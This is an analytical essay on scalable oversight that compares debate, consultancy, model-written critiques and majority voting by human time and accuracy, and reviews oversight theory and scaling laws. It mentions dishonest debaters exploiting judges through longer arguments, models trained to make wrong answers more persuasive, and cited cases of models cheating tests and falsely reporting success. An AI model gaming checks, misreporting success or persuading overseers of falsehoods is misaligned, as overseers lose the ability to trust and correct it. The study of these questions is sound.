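The figures for bits per round show the same pattern. A judge's gain is log₂ of the ratio of the final to the initial probability of the right answer, so going from 50% to certainty gains one bit and going from 50% to 25% loses one. A human debate gave the judge about 0.24 bits in total, equivalent to moving from 50% to 59%. The gain was small despite an 84% success rate because a few confident mistakes cancelled out the gains from many correct verdicts.

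The penalty also determines how much a judge must learn from another round to justify it. For a judge who starts at 50%, a round is worth the penalty if it leaves the judge at least 63% sure of one answer. Judges would have stopped earlier under a higher penalty and could have learned more before deciding under a lower one. Michael and colleagues tested only a penalty of 0.05 per round, so their accuracy figures show how the methods compare at that penalty.

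Many judges probably stopped too soon. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after one round, before either debater could respond to the other. Judges also decided after one round in 8% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. Michael and colleagues suggest that judging another round took effort that the score did not account for. However, a quarter is only about six debates, and the paper doesn't report how many debates with correct verdicts also ended after one round. If many did, stopping early may not have been the main problem.

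### Giving both methods the same number of words

Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three and limited every transcript to 900 words. A consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150. They set these limits so that debate could not do better only because its transcripts were longer. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

Equal word counts should make reading time roughly equal, so the experiment by Khan and colleagues comes closer than the one by Michael and colleagues to comparing methods at equal judge time. But judges may need longer to weigh 900 words of one-sided argument than 900 words of debate, or the reverse. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 12 found debates easier to judge and three saw no difference. Khan and colleagues do not report the time per verdict for each method. The overall average of 9.3 minutes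 covers all questions, including practice questions and those with no arguments. At the judges' pay of $35 an hour, that is about $5.40 per verdict.

The judges' work also differed despite the limits. In the simpler version of consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge only read the result. In the interactive version, the human judge wrote the questions. Debate had a clear advantage over the simpler version (p = 0.001), but its advantage over the interactive one was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

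### Critiques that found more in the same time

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. With no time limit, contractors read a summary that answered a question about a longer text, then listed as many flaws as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms written by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

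An early version of the experiment recorded both how long people worked and what they found, which is the kind of data missing from the debate studies.

| Help | Minutes per summary | Flaws found | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 8.5 |
| Four criticisms | 5.82 | 1.06 | 5.5 |
| Eight criticisms | 6.26 | 1.31 | 4.8 |

People who saw eight criticisms found 77% more flaws in the same time. Many of the extra flaws may have been trivial, since minor flaws increased the most in the main experiment. People might also have accepted criticisms that were wrong. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some contractors to write misleading summaries, each with a hard-to-spot flaw. Other contractors found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The summary writers judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid, compared with 71% of the aided ones,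 so the help did not noticeably increase the share of bad criticisms.

These figures allow a rough comparison by human time. If two people work without help and each independently misses 73% of planted flaws, at least one of them finds a given flaw 1 − 0.73² = 47% of the time. One person with the model does almost as well in half the human time. The model's advantage is probably somewhat larger than this, because two unaided readers are likely to miss the same well-hidden flaws.

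Training the model also took human time. The training data included 15,277 criticisms of such summaries and 41,724 ratings of whether a criticism was helpful. If each criticism took a minute to write and each rating took half a minute, this work alone required about 600 hours. Eight criticisms save 3.7 minutes per flaw found, so people would have to find about 9,800 flaws with the model, in roughly 7,500 summaries, to save that much time. A company that checks thousands of summaries a week would quickly reach that point, but a small research project might never do so.

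When Saunders and colleagues had their model highlight quotations relevant to each criticism, people finished a little under a minute sooner. Highlighting the longest strings of text shared by the criticism and the passage, which a simple search program can do, saved almost as much time. Experiments that test a new form of AI help should therefore compare it with an ordinary search tool as well as with no help.

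The amount of computing a method uses can also change a ranking. Saunders and colleagues also used the criticisms to help a model revise its own summaries. The revisions improved the summaries, but having the model write several revisions without criticisms and keeping the best one seemed to work better.

### One debate or five votes

This invented example adds up the human time behind a debate verdict so that debate can be compared with other methods at equal human time. Two human debaters each spend 20 minutes writing. Each also spends 30 minutes reading a source used in three debates, which adds 10 minutes per debater to each debate. The judge takes 15 minutes. Each verdict therefore takes 75 person-minutes, and 84% of verdicts are correct.

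For the same 75 minutes, five people could each check the answer alone for 15 minutes, with the source in front of them. Each is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three of them are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

so the vote is as accurate as the debate.

Errors are rarely independent, though, because a misleading passage tends to mislead several readers. In a simple model, all the judges give the same verdict on a share *ρ* of the questions, as if they were one person, and they err independently on the rest. If *p* is one judge's accuracy and *M* is the accuracy of a vote among independent judges, then

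accuracy of the vote = *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*M*

Here *ρ* is also the correlation between any two judges' errors. With *ρ* = 0.3, the five judges' accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. Matching the debate would take nine judges and 135 person-minutes.

| | Human time | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 15 minutes | 70% | 70% |
| Five judges alone, majority vote | 75 minutes | 84% | 80% |
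| One debate, human debaters | 75 minutes | 84% | 84% |
| One debate, AI debaters | 15 minutes | 84% | 84% |
| Five judges of AI debates, majority vote | 75 minutes | 97% | 93% |

If AI systems argue as well as the human debaters, a debate takes only the judge's 15 minutes of human time. Debate then has a 14-point lead over one judge alone for the same human time, and five judges of AI debates have a similar lead over five judges alone. At $35 an hour, the human debaters' 60 minutes cost $35, so AI debaters are cheaper unless the computing for a debate costs more than that. These leads depend on the AI debaters being as skilled as the humans. When GPT-4 did the debating for Michael and colleagues, accuracy was 78%, which would reduce the lead over a single judge to eight points.

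The correlation alone doesn't determine how much a vote helps. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.38. The simple model predicts that a vote of five is right 78% of the time, but it is right only 72% of the time. On the difficult questions most judges are wrong, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely.

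Correlation between votes can remove much of the benefit of majority voting. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict. This reduced its error rate from about 21% to 17%, whereas three independent judges with the same accuracy would have reduced it to 11%. Using more than three votes did not help further. In consultancy, voting slightly lowered accuracy.

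Human judges gained more, with confidence-weighted votes from up to six judges per question raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is close to what we would expect if the judges' errors were independent. But every judge had read a different debate on the question, so the vote could correct for a debater's poor choice of quotations as well as for a judge's mistake. Khan and colleagues say they don't know which mattered more. If judges' mistakes were the main problem, several people could read the same debate, but if debaters' mistakes were, each judge would need a new debate. The test also had only 47 questions, so each question changes the accuracy by about two percentage points.

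Voting without debate may improve accuracy very little. In Bowman and colleagues' five-minute reading test, it raised unaided participants' accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Having several people judge every answer is often wasteful. In the simpler version of debate, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Their overall accuracy was 88%, so they were right about 77% of the time on the rest. If two more people judged only these less confident cases, each was right 77% of the time, and their errors were independent, accuracy would rise to about 91% at an average of 16 minutes per answer. Having three people judge every answer would raise accuracy to about 95% but take 28 minutes per answer.

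### How many verdicts a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of verdicts needed for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. For accuracies of 84% and 74%, *n* is about 256. With the invented times of 66 person-minutes per debate and 68 per consultancy, an experiment with 256 of each would take about 570 person-hours. If AI systems served as the experts and each verdict took 9.3 minutes of human time, it would take about 80 person-hours and cost $2,800 in judges' pay.

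Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. A study of that size would detect a true ten-point difference slightly less than half the time. They found a significant difference (p = 0.04), which is good evidence that debate helped, but the estimate of how much it helped is imprecise, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 20 points.

Smaller differences take far more person-hours to detect. In the invented example, the debate was right 84% of the time and the five correlated voters 80%. Telling these apart would take about 1,440 debates and 1,440 majority verdicts, or 3,600 person-hours at 75 person-minutes each. Comparisons at equal cost will often have this problem, because giving the weaker method more hours tends to narrow the gap.

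An experimenter can save time by collecting nine separate judgments on each question, then averaging over all possible groups of three, five or seven to calculate what a vote of that size would have decided. Khan and colleagues did this for groups of up to six. Testing both methods on the same questions also helps, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out.

The formula assumes independent verdicts, but experiments reuse questions, stories and judges. Michael and colleagues checked whether debates on the same story tended to have similar outcomes and found little evidence that they did. Results varied more between judges, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged. After the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.049).

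### Whether judge accuracy is the right target

So far, the better method has been the one that gives more accurate verdicts for the same amount of human checking. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that accuracy is the wrong target if the purpose is to train AI systems to be honest. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer the system chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate on them and require no work from the judge. But the judge would believe a lying system just as readily, so training with this method would not reward honesty over lying.

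They propose measuring how much better a system does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*⊤ − log *p*⊥

where *p*⊤ is the probability the judge gives to the system's answer when the system argues for the true answer, and *p*⊥ is the same probability when it argues for the false one. Under OpenTrust, both are 1 and the difference is 0. If a judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A debate that leaves the judge 57% sure of the truth gives the same figure, because the false answer then has a probability of 43%.

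OpenTrust is a good reason not to let the system choose its own answer in an experiment on oversight. It is a weaker objection to the studies by Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues, which assigned consultants the wrong answer about half the time. To avoid infinite logarithms, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of their measure based on the Brier score in their own experiment. This simplifies to 2(*p*⊤ − *p*⊥). When half the assigned answers are wrong, the average probability that judges give to the truth is

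½[*p*⊤ + (1 − *p*⊥)]

and the Brier version of the agent score difference is four times this average, minus two. The two measures therefore always rank methods in the same order. The logarithmic version can rank them differently. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a difference of 0.29, while 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.51, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also repeat the criticism that consultancy is a poor comparison, since judges who always hear both sides will unsurprisingly do better than judges who, half the time, hear only the wrong side. This objection applies however one measures success, but comparing methods at equal cost partly answers it. If people with direct access to the evidence are available, debate should have to beat what they could do in the same hours. Parrish and colleagues came closer to this test, because their judges could open the story,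 and found no clear benefit from the arguments.

In a small demonstration with 100 maths problems, debate had a higher agent score difference than every other method tested, and consultancy did worse than giving the judge no help. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, not a human, and some of the systems it judged had a calculator that it lacked. The agent score difference does not include time.

With human judges, estimating the agent score difference would take fewer judgments for debate than for consultancy. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same debate whichever side is being tested, so one verdict provides both of the probabilities needed. A consultancy provides only one, so getting both for the same question requires an honest consultancy and a dishonest one, each with a different judge.

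## Testing whether a person on a clock behaves like a bounded verifier

Whatever person-minutes represent, they are a sensible unit for comparing oversight methods. Researchers often want them to represent the limited computation of the bounded verifier in complexity theory. Experiments on hurried readers can test the theory behind debate if a person with five minutes behaves like that verifier, but otherwise they mainly show how people read in a hurry.

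The analogy pairs these quantities:

| In the theory | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Computing steps | Minutes of judging |
| Limit on the number of steps | Time budget |
| Prover | The AI system or expert who argues for an answer |
| Soundness error: the highest chance of accepting any false claim, whatever the prover does | False-accept rate |
| Completeness error: the highest chance of rejecting any true claim from an honest prover | False-reject rate |

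The error rates measured in an experiment are averages, so they can be much lower than the worst-case errors used in the theory. Suppose judges accept 10% of the wrong answers to three-quarters of the questions and 90% of the wrong answers to the rest. Their false-accept rate is 30%, but their soundness error is at least 90%, because a dishonest prover could choose only questions from the second group.

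The difference matters a lot when people repeat a check. If a verifier accepts any given false claim with a probability of at most 30%, requiring the claim to pass three independent checks lowers that limit to 2.7%. If three of the judges in the example all had to accept an answer, they would still let through 18% of the wrong ones, because they tend to fail on the same questions.

### What a shorter limit does to a person

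A program limited to 50 steps instead of 100 still carries out the same first 50, but a person given one minute instead of ten may work differently from the start, for example by searching for a name instead of reading. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a one-minute check is the same as the first minute of a ten-minute check.

A theoretical verifier also follows its instructions, but some judges in the 90-second study did not use the arguments that the experiment was meant to test. Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 of the judges afterwards, and 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the beginning or had given up on them as too misleading. Judges who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy.

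Judges also responded to features of the arguments that had nothing to do with the truth. Ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, and each extra quotation raised it by 4.2 points. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so length did not indicate which answer was right. A dishonest debater could exploit this by writing more. A proof of soundness rules out such tricks in advance because it covers every message a prover could send.

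An experiment tests only the people or models that took part, and Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem with AI agents that do safety research, because optimisation skews their mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Allowing for a checker who makes mistakes

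In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc keep the guarantee against every prover but let the human verifier make mistakes. A person reviews one fixed claim by asking an AI system for details and checking them. Two numbers describe each check:

*q* = the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly

*c* = the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly

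A false claim is certain to fail if the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the claim. That happens with a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The bound is calculated for the worst case, in which every mistake by the human checker lets the false claim through. If *q* is 20%, a perfect checker passes a false claim at most 20% of the time. This limit rises to 28% for a checker who gets 90% of checks right and to 60% for one who gets half right.

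Now suppose the person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after *n* passes. The bounds multiply:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − *c*₁(1 − *q*)] × … × [1 − *c*ₙ(1 − *q*)]

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ *a*₁*c*₁ × … × *a*ₙ*c*ₙ

Here *a* is the lowest chance that an honest system gives an adequate reply. The checks need not be independent, because Zhang and colleagues require that each bound hold regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail.

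In the worked example, *q* is 20% and every reply is adequate. The person does the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The targets are to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones.

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
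| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | less than 0.00001% | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | less than 0.00001% | 22.0% | No |

Any number of checks from two to 11 meets both targets. A reviewer who wants to save time can stop at two, using a rule given in the paper. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and, after each pass, divides it by that check's bound. The reviewer accepts once the score reaches 10, which is 1 divided by the 10% target. In the example, the score is 4.7 after one pass and 22 after two.

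The range is this wide only if the checker is very reliable. If *c* were 90% for every check, exactly two checks would work, because a third could raise the share of true claims rejected to 27%. If *c* were below about 89.4%, no number of checks would be guaranteed to meet both targets.

The 90-second study gives a rough idea of how reliable hurried people are. About a tenth of the tasks that Parrish and colleagues set were catch trials, and in some of these the wrong option came with an argument for a different question. Median accuracy was 88.9% among workers who had completed at least five catch trials. Each trial had two options, so some correct answers were probably guesses. If workers guessed whenever they failed to carry out the check, they did only about 78% of the checks correctly.

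Trained reviewers with more time might do much better than online workers with 90 seconds. But a better average would not be enough, because *c* has to hold for every reply a system might give, including an accurate reply whose layout makes it hard to check.

### Effort, load and expertise

Zhang and colleagues suggest a formula for how *c* might depend on the person and the task:

*c* = *f*(*e*, *ξ*) × exp(−*ℓ* ÷ *r*(*ξ*))

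In this formula, *e* is the effort spent on the check and *ξ* is the person's expertise, including access to tools. The load *ℓ* is how much material the person has to read and keep in mind. The function *f* rises with effort and expertise, and *r* rises with expertise, so a heavy load does less harm to an expert.

If the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, each extra check leaves less for the others. With the paper's parameters and the same targets as before, a budget of 20 units of effort allows two to four checks, and a budget of 180 allows two to ten. The units do not convert to minutes, and Zhang and colleagues present both the formula and the numbers as illustrations.

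With the numbers in this example, a reviewer who spends no effort still carries out the first check correctly 93% of the time, which is generous. In timed experiments, people who have had no time to find anything useful perform at chance, so effort probably matters much more for real reviewers than it does here.

The assumed loads can also decide which way of checking looks better. Suppose an AI system has multiplied two 20-by-20 matrices (grids of numbers). A reviewer could redo the whole multiplication or run five quick random tests, each of which exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues give both methods the same total effort and set limits of 5% for false accepts and 10% for false rejects. The full recalculation could accept up to 6.2% of wrong results, narrowly exceeding the 5% limit, while the random tests accept at most 3.3% and meet both limits. Nobody has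 measured the load for people, and if the value assumed for the full recalculation is halved, its false-accept bound falls to 3.4% and it meets both limits too.

Small checks are of little use if each covers too little of the claim. Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule's 100 requirements at random and gets 90% of checks right. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each check has only a 0.9% chance of exposing it. To get the false-accept bound down to 5%, the organiser would need 332 checks in a row to pass, which would take about five and a half hours at a minute each. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less than two hours.

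Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested this with people. In their simulations, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 played the verifier and questioned a stronger model about its answers. On GPQA questions, it accepted 15% of the stronger model's false first answers and 67% of the true ones without revision. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection, it accepted 32% of the false ones and 25% of the true ones. The verifier was useful on GPQA but not on Humanity's Last Exam, which is a reason to doubt that a person's error rates would carry over between tasks.

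A proposed experiment would divide people into three groups. The first would check the whole claim at once, the second would check parts of it against a fixed set of evidence, and the third would check parts and ask the system for evidence. Everyone would have the same total time limit, including time spent choosing questions. Records of the individual checks would show whether true claims failed because evidence was missing or because reviewers misread it.

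### Theories in which the human is always right

Most debate theory excludes human error by definition. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) represent human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. The verifier is an algorithm that consults this oracle, and they measure the human oversight required by the number of questions it asks. They prove that two competing AI systems can settle the result of any polynomial-length computation with a constant number of questions, provided that people could in principle have checked the whole written argument. The honest system needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

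In this model, the person's answers define what is correct, so their judgment can't be a false accept. The person also takes no time to answer. An experiment that measures minutes and errors therefore measures two things the theorem leaves out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow human answers to vary. In their example, an AI system reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. The system must state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

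The number of raters this takes depends on *K*, the most that the final result can shift for each unit of change in the probabilities of human answers. When *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million human judgments to settle one objection. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this number greatly, but it could still be too large to collect in practice, even though it is constant in the asymptotic sense.

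*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a later protocol for arguments whose flaws nobody can find. For example, a computer can quickly show that a huge number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater who insists the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which. Under the protocol, the opponent gives each claim a probability instead of picking one to attack. The debater who made the claims then has to point to a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the opponent wins.

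An honest debater can be sure of winning only with a stable argument. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that rests on 50 studies out of 99 is far less stable, since a single mistake would overturn it.

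Stability makes scattered errors in the supporting claims less harmful. It does not protect against a mistake by the human who judges the last claim, because the proof treats that judgment as the truth. The guarantee against dishonest debaters also holds only on average over many questions, but Li and colleagues extended it to each individual question. They also proved that, up to constant factors, no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do better than theirs. Further progress therefore requires some assumption about how people judge, which experiments could provide.

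In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single prover and assume that the task's result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the prover's reported answers. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the answers, a prover has to falsify more than 1% to change it, and about 300 random checks would catch at least one false answer 95% of the time.

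To make more tasks robust in this way, Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Majority voting helps with independent errors, but less with the systematic ones that Recchia and colleagues attribute to evaluators' biases.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers the assumption that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. But debaters who play to win may steer the debate towards unusual questions. If people are wrong on 2% of ordinary questions, but half of all debates end on a question they get wrong, the judge's error rate is 50%. An experimenter should therefore measure errors on the questions that trained debaters leave for the judge.

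A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide at least a partial standard for comparison.

### When each person judges one step

All these protocols depend on people's ability to judge a small piece of an argument. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Its staff wrote claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews, and used only claims whose truth or falsity they were at least 90% sure of. They backed each claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with quotations, and a second staff member added quotations that pointed the other way. Each participant saw one step, such as a sub-claim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. A claim passed only if all its steps did.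 Ought calls this method factored evaluation.

The analysis covered 49 claims and 207 steps, and participants made an average of seven or eight judgments per step. When people saw only the claims, they guessed right on 20 out of 51, no better than chance. Judging the steps gave better results, but people disagreed so widely about the same step that the outcome depended on how Ought combined their estimates. The table shows three possible rules for combining them, with error rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

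| A step passes if | False accepts | False rejects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest estimate (1st percentile) is above 29% | 4% | 63% | 67% |
| The 25th-percentile estimate is above 50% | 32% | 50% | 59% |
| The median estimate is above 75% | 16% | 75% | 55% |

Ought explored these settings after collecting the data, so a rule that looks good here might do worse on new claims.

Under the 25th-percentile rule, half the true claims passed. The average claim had about four steps, so if every step was equally likely to pass, each passed about 85% of the time. At that rate, even a two-step review would reject 28% of true claims. But mistakes by the staff who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 false rejects. The 85% therefore corresponds to *a* multiplied by *c* in the model of Zhang and colleagues, and *c* alone may have been higher.

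Two of the false claims show why it helps to separate *q* from *c*. The first was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The sub-claims showed only that the reviewer was glad the film had spread. A careful judge could have noticed the gap, so accepting this step was a mistake in carrying out the check. The second was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations referred to them as "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but no short quotation made this clear, so even a judge who made no mistakes might have accepted that step.

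More time might have helped a judge notice the missing evidence about the political message, but it could not have helped with the activists, because the judge never saw the rest of the review.

Ought acknowledges that some participants judged more than one step of the same argument, and that the staff who wrote the claims knew what the experiment was for. It also suspects that the task was not clear enough, and suggests starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the instructions rather than from a general inability to judge single steps.

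### Four tests for a time-limited study

An experimenter can test whether a hurried person is equivalent to a bounded verifier by looking for results that would count against it, but can't prove the equivalence. The table applies three such tests to existing studies.

| Study and time limits | Does the limit constrain judges? | Does accuracy rise with time? | Do methods keep their ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
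| Pang and colleagues, 45 seconds or no limit | Yes | Yes, from 48% to 91% | Only one method |
| Parrish and colleagues, 60 to 120 seconds | Unclear | Hardly at all | Unclear |
| Parrish and colleagues, five minutes | Probably not for most | Only one limit | Only one limit |
| Bowman and colleagues, five minutes | For four of the five readers | Only one limit | Only one limit |
| Wen and colleagues, three minutes of reading | Probably | Only one limit | Only one limit |
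| Rahbariasl, 15 to 60 seconds | For some | Slightly | Yes, for excerpts and full articles |

To find out whether a time limit constrains judges, the experimenter can randomly assign some of them to work without one. If those judges take no longer and make no fewer errors, the limit is not what makes the others weak. By this test, the limit in Pang and colleagues' study clearly constrained the judges. The 90-second study had no group without a limit, so it can't show whether its limit constrained them.

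Accuracy should also rise with time, at least over some range. A verifier can always ignore extra steps, so a larger budget can't make the best possible verifier worse. If people became reliably less accurate with more time, for example because of boredom, the analogy would fail. Flat accuracy is a less serious problem, since extra steps can also fail to help a program. But where accuracy is flat, as it was between 60 and 120 seconds, a shorter limit doesn't make the judge weaker, so an experimenter can't use it to represent a larger gap between the judge and the system.

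The ranking of methods matters because an experiment at one time limit may guide decisions about overseers who have more or less time. The ranking held in Rahbariasl's study of search results. People judged more accurately from excerpts than from full articles at both 15 and 60 seconds, although the difference in d′ shrank from 0.23 to 0.04. There is little evidence on whether rankings hold for debate. In two studies by Parrish and colleagues, arguments gave no clear benefit at 90 seconds or at five minutes, but the studies used different judges, arguments and payments.

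A proper test of the ranking takes many verdicts. Suppose that with a one-minute limit, one method is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and that with five minutes both reach 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the ten-point advantage has disappeared, an experimenter needs about 490 verdicts for each combination of method and limit. Across the four combinations, that is nearly 2,000 verdicts and up to 98 hours of judging. Detecting only the one-minute advantage would take about 580 verdicts in total.

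The remaining test is whether limiting time gives the same result as hiding information. Existing studies found different results under the two conditions, but they also differed in what they compared debate with. Debate did well in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, where judges never saw the story and had either a debate or a single consultant. It gave no clear benefit in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, where judges had quotations and limited time with the story, whether or not they also saw arguments.

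A fair test would compare debate with consultancy both when the story is hidden from judges and when they have two minutes of access to it, using the same questions and debaters. If debate had a similar advantage in both settings, experimenters could use a time limit as an easy substitute for hiding the story. If the advantage disappeared once judges could open the story, results from one kind of study would be weak evidence about the other.

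## Projecting from minutes of judging to much stronger AI systems

Even if a time limit passes all four of these tests, the results might not apply to much stronger AI systems. In the experiments so far, judges spent between a few seconds and about half an hour on each answer. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

To apply the experiments to much stronger AI systems, researchers have to extrapolate to longer tasks, to larger capability gaps between the system and the judge, and to systems trained against the judge. Any one of these extrapolations could fail while the others hold, but arguments about oversight often treat them as one.

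### Longer tasks

Suppose the six-minute judges from the invented case have to review a day's work by an AI system, which would take 80 six-minute checks, or eight hours, to cover in full. As before, they accept 30% of the parts that contain an error and reject 10% of the parts that don't. If the work contains one error and a judge has time to check only one part, picked at random, the judge accepts the work 89% of the time. The judge would accept flawless work 90% of the time, so the check is almost useless.

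A judge who checks all 80 parts, and rejects the work if any part fails, will catch nearly all flawed work. But if each check wrongly rejects 10% of sound parts, only about one flawless project in 4,600 would pass all 80. For 90% of flawless projects to pass, the false-reject rate for each part would have to be about 0.13%. A sensible reviewer would recheck a suspicious part before rejecting the whole project, but each recheck adds to the eight hours.

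A six-minute result therefore carries over to a day's work only if the judge can check the parts separately, stays as accurate in the eighth hour as in the first, and raises few false alarms. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe work that may not divide into separately checkable parts. A long piece of writing can contradict itself across sections, and a coding agent can make a series of edits that look fine one at a time. If the judge had to compare every pair of the day's 80 parts, the 3,160 comparisons would take 316 hours at six minutes each.

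The projection also assumes that the mix of errors stays the same, which it may not if longer tasks are also harder. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Judges who have practised on honest mistakes in short answers may not be looking for cheating or false reports of success.

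### Larger gaps, with models as judges

A result can hold across a larger capability gap only if the judge can still recognise an error when someone points it out. Experimenters can't easily test this with people, because they can't recruit judges with a wide range of reasoning ability. They can instead use weaker AI models as judges and choose how much weaker those models are.

Using models as judges also saves human time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses 507 human verdicts and more than 75,000 model verdicts. People would have needed about 11,600 hours to give 75,000 verdicts at 9.3 minutes each, the time Khan and colleagues' judges took.

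*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early large comparison of debate, consultancy and judges answering alone. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of different strengths judged 128 questions from each of nine tasks. All of these models are now far behind the best available. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but they were more accurate with debate than when answering alone only for some tasks and judges.

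Kenton and colleagues found that, on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse. They suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments and that Pro 1.5 was already as capable as the debaters. If so, the benefit of debate rises and then falls as the capability gap between judge and debaters widens, and a positive result at one gap doesn't show what would happen at a larger one. They also consider it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow arguments made by superhuman AI.

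### A formula for the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe the effect of the gap mathematically. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer, the Guard, and a system that tries to defeat oversight, the Houdini. Both have Elo ratings, a measure of skill that comes from chess, and the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

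where *E*_H and *E*_G are the Houdini's and the Guard's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it 9%.

A model's rating in the game depends on its general ability *g*, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena:

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ if *g* ≤ *g*₁

*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + α(*g* − *g*₁) if *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂

*E*(*g*) = *E*₂ if *g* ≥ *g*₂

Below *g*₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly. Above *g*₂, more ability no longer helps, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. Between these points, skill rises linearly with ability, with slope α.

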